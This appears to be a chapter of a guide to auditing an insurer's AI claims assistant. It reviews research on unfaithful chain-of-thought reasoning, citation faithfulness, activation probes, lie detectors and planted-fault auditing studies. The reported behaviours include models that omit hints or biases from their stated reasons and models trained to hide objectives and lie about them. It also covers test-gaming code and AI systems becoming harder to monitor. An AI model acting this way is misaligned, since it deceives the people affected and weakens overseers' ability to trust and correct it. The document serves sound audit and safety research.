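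Companies may also have a language model turn attributions into a letter for the customer, which can introduce new errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked whether such letters correctly stated which way each feature had pushed the decision. Two small models got the direction right only 71–76% of the time. Across all the models, 86% of direction errors presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the unfavourable decision. When nothing in the prompt seemed to justify that decision, the models sometimes invented a reason. An auditor should therefore check both that the attributions match the model and that the letter matches the attributions.

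### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that influenced it too. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews experiments from 2023 in which models could still reach the correct answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it.

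In another test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

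Young repeated the experiment with 498 exam questions on 12 open-weight models available in early 2026. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In these runs, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size only weakly predicted it. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5%.

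These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they do not show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends heavily on the judging method. For the same Qwen3.5-27B responses, it was 68.3% with one automated judge and 98.9% with another procedure. An auditor who reports such a rate should also describe the judging method and check a sample by hand.

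Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation between runs. In those cases the hint had no influence for the reasoning to mention, which would make the rates look too low.

The finding most relevant to the insurer is that a simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The claims assistant's short statement of reasons is part of its final answer, so an auditor should also ask for the chain of thought, if the vendor makes it available and the insurer has stored it.

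Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard benchmarks with unmodified prompts. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Adding a postcode to 1,000 claims

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed a test that suits business decisions better. They tested seven models from 2025 on pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one attribute. They checked whether the attribute changed the models' decisions and whether the models' reasoning cited it as a justification.

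In one loan test with 2,500 applications, the pairs differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair, both applications had the same debt-to-income ratio. The model described the ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected one application, but wrote that good credit outweighed it when it approved the other.

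The insurer's auditor can run a similar test with postcodes. Because random sampling alone could explain a single changed recommendation, the auditor takes 1,000 old claims without postcodes and submits each one three times: as it stands, with a meaningless reference number added, and with the claimant's postcode added. The reference number is a control, which shows how often recommendations change when the added line should not matter. Suppose the results are:

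| Line added | Recommendation became less favourable | Recommendation became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 10 | 10 |
| Postcode | 50 | 10 |

If the postcode had no effect, its 60 changes should split about evenly between the two columns. A split as uneven as 50 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The postcode therefore affects the recommendations. On balance, it makes them less favourable for about 40 claims in 1,000.

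The auditor then reads the reasons given in the 60 changed cases and finds that six (10%) cite the postcode. About 20 of the changes would probably have happened anyway, which leaves about 40 where the postcode mattered. Even if all six mentions are among those 40, the assistant cited the postcode in only 15% of them. The other explanations might cite late reporting or thin evidence, which were equally present when the assistant recommended payment.

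This doesn't yet prove unfair treatment. The policy might have a special flood clause for some areas, in which case the postcode would be a legitimate factor and the assistant's only fault would be not mentioning it. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise use "bias" to mean any systematic shift and leave its fairness to a separate judgement.

A test that finds no bias also doesn't rule one out, because it covers only the attributes someone thought to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest attributes, which helps, but when they secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their method detected only 85% of the planted biases.

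### How far written reasoning can be monitored

Researchers increasingly study monitorability, a more modest aim, instead of perfect faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought that omits many influences could still reveal that an agent plans to skip a required check.

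*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about the process, such as which steps led to an answer, from questions about properties of the output. A monitor that reliably detects one kind of property may miss another, so an auditor cannot verify a claim as vague as "we monitor the model's reasoning."

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade chains of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly. But the measure does not test models trying to evade monitoring, and full coverage does not guarantee faithfulness. The loan refusal that cited only debt and income could score full marks for coverage, because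 those figures are enough to argue for a refusal, even if the sentence about religion changed the outcome.

More recent results are less encouraging. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, including the need to write reasoning down. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Most household claims are probably easier than these problems, so such a model could settle one without relying on the reasons it writes.

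### Whether a cited document supports the answer

The insurer's software numbers the policy clauses it retrieves, and the system prompt tells the model to put the matching number after each statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. Some systems write the answer first and look for a source afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful.

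Correctness is easier to check, and many citations are incorrect. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a paper from the accounting firm PwC, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. More searching lowered this share. As the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

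The scoring was strict because it treated a citation at the end of a passage as also covering the uncited sentences before it. Choosing among a few policy clauses is easier than searching the web, so the insurer should measure its own assistant's rate.

Correct citations can also give a one-sided picture. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that the documents an agent reads are a selective sample, because what it finds early influences its later searches. In the claims system, the search might retrieve an exclusion for gradual leaks but not the exception for hidden pipes. The assistant would then cite the exclusion accurately and still refuse a valid claim. To catch this error, the auditor must search the whole document store, not just the cited clauses.

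### Whether the document caused the answer

Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness by copying a short phrase from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. When they asked the same question again, the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases. That widely quoted figure comes from one 2024 model, Command R+, and the experiment had no control.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with controls on a smaller 2024 model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations switched like this for 9–15% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia,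 and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The lower rates don't show that citations have improved since 2024, because the model and the scoring were different.

The controls mattered most in another version of the test, where the researchers added the words to passages that the model already cited for a different sentence. Without the added words, the model cited these passages every time, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. With the added words, it cited them in 79–90% of cases, a rate that would look terrible without the control.

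Deleting the cited document can give an ambiguous result, although it seems a more direct test. If the auditor deletes the clause on reporting deadlines and the assistant still refuses a late claim, it may never have used the clause, or it may have used the clause the first time and relied on its training the second. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that deletion methods were only slightly better than chance at separating statements based on the documents from those based on the model's memory.

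Their own method changes a fact instead of deleting it. Suppose the policy requires customers to report damage within 30 days. In a test copy of the document store, the auditor changes the deadline to 10 days wherever it appears and submits a claim for damage reported on day 20. If the assistant cites the clause but still gives the deadline as 30 days, the figure came from its memory, provided the prompt doesn't contain it either.

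Abbas and colleagues applied this method to six small open-weight models from 2024 and found that 1.2–15.7% of statements came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of these statements, about as often as to the rest. The measured rate depends on how implausible the substitute is. For one model, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, while moving it by more than a century gave 16.3%. The auditor should therefore choose a believable deadline, such as ten days rather than ten minutes.

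Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a statement, but it could not identify which statements came from the model's memory. This was partly because the checker was weak, since the altered passages contradicted those statements and a simple comparison of dates would have caught them. In normal use, though, the document usually agrees with the model's memory, and then no check of support can show which of the two produced the answer.

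For agents that search several times, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a more careful deletion test. The researcher removes one document from one search's results and replays the agent from that point, using its log to keep every earlier step the same. An insurer could run this test only if its logs contain the search results as well as the final answer.

### Using explanations that are only partly faithful

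Some researchers conclude that unfaithful explanations cannot support assurance. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, call monitoring through stated reasoning unreliable. The argument is strongest for individual decisions. A customer who asks why an insurer refused a claim needs the reason for that refusal, and a model whose explanations are usually right may give a wrong one that looks no different.

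Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend explanations by measuring how well they help an observer predict a model's other decisions. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Five other models predicted the decision on the second case from the decision on the first, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

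(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain, so a rise from 80% to 84% scores 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20%. Explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 family, scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

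However, about 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men to spare the women.

The two sets of results are compatible. An explanation can help predict most decisions by correctly naming income as the main factor, yet leave out religion, which changes only a few. For the insurer, those few may be the decisions that break the law, so a good average score does not show that the stated reasons are complete.

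An auditor can still use each explanation as a prediction to test. For example, the auditor can randomly select 300 refusals that the assistant attributed to late reporting, change the dates so that the reports are on time, resubmit the claims and count how many refusals still cite late reporting. Any that do are faults the auditor might not have thought to look for without the explanation. If there are none, the reporting date matters as stated, but the postcode may also matter.

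Companies can build such checks into the system. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) did this for an assistant that sorts money-laundering alerts. With the checks, the assistant scored 0.76 on updating its reasons and citations when key evidence was removed, up from 0.57 with document retrieval alone. The improvement is useful, but the score is still well below what an auditor would need to accept the assistant's reasons without testing them.

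According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more basic objection, that all these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how it works inside. Such tests may be enough for a customer complaining about a refused claim, who mainly needs to know which facts would have changed the decision. To study the mechanism, researchers need the model's activations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, for example, van Dort and Heuss (2026) altered activations in a small model and found that its citations relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. They also found that the citation process can run separately from the one that produces the answer.

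## Experiments that read a model's internal activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. These numbers may contain information that the claims assistant's written reasons leave out, such as whether the model represents its answer as true. Researchers can look for this information with several methods, which differ in how much model access and labelled data they need.

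### Training a probe on activations

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the claims model represents a claim as late. The auditor runs 1,000 claims with known dates through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits the weights so that late claims score high and punctual ones score low. If the layer had only two activations, a and b, the finished probe might be:

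score = 2a − b − 1
probability of "late" = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))

A claim with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 2, which gives an 88% probability of "late". A claim with a = 0.5 and b = 1 scores −1, which gives 27%.

If the assistant refuses a claim because it was reported late, but the probe gives "late" a probability of 3%, the stated reason conflicts with what the model seems to represent. The auditor could check the dates here. Probes are more useful for properties that nobody can check by reading the claim, such as whether the model is stating something it represents as false.

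A probe may also pick up the wrong property. If the late claims in the training set happen to be longer, the probe may measure length rather than lateness. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only the property that someone labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder trains without labels. It is a separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from as few of them as possible. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use three units of the first feature and four of the second, but training favours five units of the third because that takes only one feature.

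The features come without names, so a person or another model has to read the texts on which each feature is most active and work out what they have in common. If the third feature is most active on letters about missed deadlines, the auditor might call it "late reporting". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes naming as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable, because a label that fits one set of texts may not fit another.

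A newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a list of activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. The rebuilt lists captured 60–80% of the variation in the original activations.

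Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred, from weak clues, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

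The descriptions can also be wrong. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check them by other means. Training the tool for longer does not reliably help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. Results improved early in training, but some got worse with long training.

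### Tracing an answer and changing a feature

An attribution graph shows how features influence each other and the answer. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method. Researchers build a "replacement model" that imitates part of the original network using more interpretable features, then calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly.

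Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the real one. Researchers test it with an intervention, in which they change a feature inside the real model and observe the output. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the answer depends on the Texas features, whereas a probe could only have shown that the model represents Texas.

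The same study found a mismatch between the model's computation and its written reasoning. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model cannot calculate this cosine, but it wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for these numbers moved the response away from 0.8.

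Lindsey and colleagues could also show the hint's effect without reading the model's activations, because changing the user's suggested answer changed the model's reasoning to match. The graph added an account of how this happened but couldn't explain why the model attended to the hint.

The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then they covered a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In the cosine example, the researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find. The claims assistant's input is much longer than these prompts because it includes pages of policy clauses.

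| Method | Access needed | Labelled data needed | Can it detect a mismatch with what the model writes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from at least one layer | Examples with and without the property | Yes, for that property, if the probe works on the new cases |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | None for training; someone must name the features | It can suggest one |
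| Natural language autoencoder | Activations, and copies of the model to train | No labels for what the activations mean | It can suggest one, with some false details |
| Attribution graph | Weights, activations and a replacement model | None for training; someone must name the features | Yes, on prompts where the graph is readable |
| Intervention | Ability to change activations while the model runs | None, but the auditor needs a hypothesis | It can confirm that a feature the model does not mention affects the answer |

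### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

White-box access is hard to negotiate, so it matters whether more data could substitute for it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this on three audit tasks. For each task they trained small neural networks, which they also call probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied each probe's level of access to the audited model, number of queries, and number of parameters, and ran every combination 64 times. The lowest level of access was the model's output. Higher levels added raw scores or word probabilities, and then hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

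In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If the classifier approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.10. The targets were 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data. Extra access reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages. To compare how the insurer treats two groups of customers, an auditor would do better to ask for more cases than for the model's weights.

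For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a lie detector, this is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores every lie above every honest reply gets 1.

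The second task was to detect swapped responses, in which a dishonest developer receives one query but returns the model's response to another. This is one way a company could show auditors better answers than customers get. Goyal and colleagues made the swaps hard to detect by using the response to a similar input that the classifier placed in the opposite class with about the same confidence.

A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the amount of data or computing power. Adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08, averaged across all amounts of data and computing power, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05. The first layer probably retains details of the input that later layers discard, and these help reveal that the response belongs to a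 different query. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even full access left many swaps undetected at typical settings. The experiment also assumed that the developer returns real activations, but from the wrong input. Fabricating consistent activations for every layer would be harder than changing one answer, but the study did not test whether probes would catch fabricated ones.

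The third task was lie detection in four open-weight language models from 2024 and 2025, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were told either to be truthful or to deceive, and had to say whether simple statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and reply but not the instructions.

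| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 without any. The first visible layer added 0.13 to AUROC and each further layer at most 0.01, so a vendor that refuses full access could still provide most of the benefit by sharing a single layer. The trade-off between layer access and more transcripts differed between models, however. With the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Results for Mistral also kept improving with deeper layers, and more data could make up for having no hidden layers.

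The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of hidden layers. Before the first hidden layer, the probe received only eight numbers summarising the word probabilities, whereas each hidden layer gave it 256. A fuller record of the probabilities might have narrowed the gap, and vendors can provide such a record more easily than they can provide activations.

### Lies of a kind the probe has not seen

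The same probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on other types of lie. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the type used in training to 0.67 on new types. In one new type, a model under pressure from a user with harmful intentions chose a different answer than it did in neutral conditions. On this type, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47.

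Probes trained on more data often transferred slightly worse, plausibly because they had partly learned to recognise when a model had been instructed to deceive. Nobody instructs the claims assistant to deceive, so a probe trained on examples of instructed deception might be useless for checking the assistant's reasons, even if it scored almost perfectly in the vendor's own tests.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a similar drop with models trained to lie. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. For example, some models treated the user as female when choosing French word endings, but denied knowing the user's sex. The researchers checked each model's written reasoning to make sure that it represented the hidden fact, because a model that had come to accept the false statement would not be lying.

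The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. An established probe scored 0.85 on lies that the prompt requested, but only 0.52 on models trained to lie. The researchers' own probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the models trained to lie, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie.

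Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors are far from being able to support confident claims about what a model believes, which they call the "strong hope". They still consider it plausible that lie detectors could be one useful tool among many, which they call the "weak hope".

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues gave the best reply to this objection four months later, in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained probes on activations from six layers, using a much larger and more varied collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a falsehood. They then questioned eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Two models might give the same denial of the same goal when only one of them had it, and with the written reasoning removed, nobody could tell from the text which denial was false.

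The probes could detect the lies in most of the eight models. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. This is good evidence that activations can provide information the transcript cannot, and that the earlier failures were partly due to narrow training data. It does not show that the probes will work on kinds of lies that haven't been tested.

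An auditor's choice of system prompt can greatly affect how many false denials a probe catches. One of the eight models steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with users of the free service. When the system prompt described an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest ones. When the prompt described a free user, the probe caught only 2% of false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal of steering customers when it is serving free users.

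Even with the good result's error rates, a probe would raise many false alarms if lies were rare. If ten of 10,000 replies were lies, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 200 honest replies. Someone would have to investigate more than 20 alarms for each lie found.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler measure. They asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No", regardless of which it would have answered. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. On this test, an auditor could have got much the same result from word probabilities without access to the activations.

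All these detectors look for statements that the model represents as false. If the claims assistant refuses a claim because of the postcode but gives late reporting as the reason, the model may not represent that explanation as false. A lie detector could then correctly find no lie even though the explanation is unfaithful.

### Planting a fault and asking investigators to find it

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so researchers test audit methods on models in which they have planted a fault. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, so the model recommended adding chocolate to soup. Further training taught the model to hide that it was exploiting these biases.

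Three of four teams of investigators found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The team that didn't find it had only API access, according to Goyal and colleagues. Teams given the weights also got the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the activations contributed, although it is often used to argue for white-box access.

Later work on the same model helps separate the two. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short test prompts when they were formatted as a conversation, but in only one when they were not. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested second poem from about 48% to 12%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents descriptions of the model's activations, and these agents found the root cause more often than agents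 with other tools. They could do so without the training data.

*AuditBench* compares tools on many more faults. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

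With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the agent studied the responses:

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Requests for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the investigator had already written | 51.6% |

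White-box tools raised auditing success on some models and lowered it on others. On the models easiest to audit, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. On one model, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16 by showing the agent features about regulation, which prompted it to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools each succeeded in 15 runs on that model.

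Part of the difficulty was that the agent didn't use the evidence well. One model cheated on programming problems with code written only to pass the tests. The autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions and missed the fault. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might have done better. The label "black-box" can also mislead, because an ordinary chat service may not let an auditor drop the chat format or write the start of an answer.

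How researchers plant a fault strongly affects whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same habits in small models by several methods and made sure that each version showed its habit about equally often. One tool identified the habit 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which uses medical questions, also reports that audit results correlated with measures of how realistic a planted-fault model is. A tool's success rate on one set of planted faults is therefore a weak guide to its success on faults that arise by accident.

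Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in real conversations instead of planting faults, and found its causes by editing the prompts. Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in one of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b.

An AI agent then tried to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) did not improve its predictions. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Natural language autoencoders explicitly stated a cause for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

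This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to identify the reason for a refusal from a list of features. It doesn't cover interventions, because Karvonen and colleagues barred the agent from changing activations. They did so because changing activations could have come too close to running the experiment the agent was meant to predict.

### Leads, hypotheses and certificates

These experiments support using activations to find leads. A lead can point to a problem that nobody thought to test for, like the mistranslated training examples. The auditor can then check it with altered prompts or a search of the records, and loses some time if it is false. Black-box tools found more of the planted faults in *AuditBench*, so it makes sense to try them first and use activations to look for what they miss.

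Internal methods can also test a specific hypothesis, sometimes better than altering the inputs can. An auditor might suspect, for example, that the claims assistant penalises claimants from a poor neighbourhood. Deleting the postcode may not be an adequate test, because the model could infer the neighbourhood from other details. If the auditor can find a feature that represents the neighbourhood, suppressing it removes the inference, whichever details it came from.

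The auditor would run the same 1,000 claims three times: normally, with that feature suppressed, and with an unrelated feature of similar strength suppressed as a control. If refusals in the neighbourhood fall only in the second run, the feature probably contributes to them. If nothing changes, the hypothesis may still be right, since the model could also represent the neighbourhood in other features.

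Certifying that a fault is absent is much harder. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden fault, and uses a tool that finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to:

(0.20 × 0.42) ÷ (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) ≈ 9.5%

On the *AuditBench* models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%. At that rate, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 16%. This calculation assumes that the tool finds real faults as often as planted ones, which nobody has established.

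Testing every possibility is rarely practical. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies models that secretly favour one person or organisation, and only in certain situations. An auditor could test each combination of beneficiary and situation with perhaps 20 conversations. For 40 possible beneficiaries and 50 situations, that would take 40,000 conversations, and the true combination might not be on the list. The paper suggests that white-box methods may do better, but does not test them.

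As an example of what a certificate would have to state, Cooney and colleagues give a probability of at least 95% that a model does not believe it has a given goal. No published detector comes close to supporting this claim for a model that may have learned to hide the goal. An auditor can honestly report which properties the probes covered, how the probes performed on known cases, and that they flagged nothing in the sample.

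### When the company only rents the model

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats a company that deploys someone else's model, as our insurer does, as the typical grey-box investigator. The insurer's auditor cannot train a probe on the vendor's model, trace an attribution graph or suppress a feature, and ordinary logs cannot replace these experiments, however many the auditor collects.

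Word probabilities are the easiest data to request from a vendor. If the vendor's API returns them, the auditor can ask the model after each recommendation whether the stated reason is true, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The auditor would first need to test this method on claims already known to be true or false, because a probability that signals a false statement in one model may be normal in another.

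The insurer could also ask the vendor to run a probe on the vendor's computers and return only the scores. This would keep the weights secret, and the finding that one hidden layer gives most of the benefit suggests it need not be expensive. The vendor would have to use the insurer's real system prompt and claims, and disclose what kinds of statement the probe was trained on. The auditor would still rely on the vendor to run the right model and report the scores honestly. Mixing in cases with known answers would offer some protection, as long as the vendor could not recognise them.

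The insurer would have to switch to an open-weight model and host it in order to examine the internals itself. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models and lets users change features and observe the effect. The library needs transcoders, which are replacement components trained for the particular model, so the insurer would have to choose a model that already has them or pay to train them.

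An insurer that hosts an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for claims work can also keep the original and compare the two. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results when they could compare a model with the version from before the fault was planted. However, any fault already in the insurer's original model would be in both versions.

Studying an open-weight model while still renting a different one would achieve much less. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same habits in two small models and found that methods that made a habit hard to detect in one model did not always do so in the other. Activations from the open-weight model can help an auditor decide what to test on the vendor's model, but evidence about the vendor's model has to come from that model.

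## Evidence from logs and from checks of which model is running

An insurer that rents its model cannot inspect the activations, but it can record what it sends to the model and what comes back. That record helps with a disputed claim only if it is complete and nobody has altered it. Test results apply to live claims only if the same model handles the tests and the claims. Auditors have separate methods for checking the record and for checking which model is running.

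### What to record for one claim

To reconstruct the £4,200 refusal from March, the auditor needs the following.

| Field | What the insurer should store | What the auditor can then find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim and attachments exactly as the software sent them | What the assistant had in front of it |
| Model | The model requested and the version label returned | Whether the label changed between two claims |
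| Prompt | The system prompt's version number and full text | Which rules applied that day |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and, where the API accepts one, the seed | Whether chance could explain a different answer |
| Retrieved passages | The text of each clause and the version of its document | Whether the search found the exception for hidden pipes |
| Tool calls | What the assistant asked each tool and what came back | Whether a lookup failed |
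| Filter results | What each filter changed or blocked | Whether the model or a filter produced the final wording |
| Human action | Who reviewed the claim, what they saw and what they decided | Whether anyone really considered the refusal |
| Time | The start and end of every step, from one clock | Whether a prompt change came before or after the claim |

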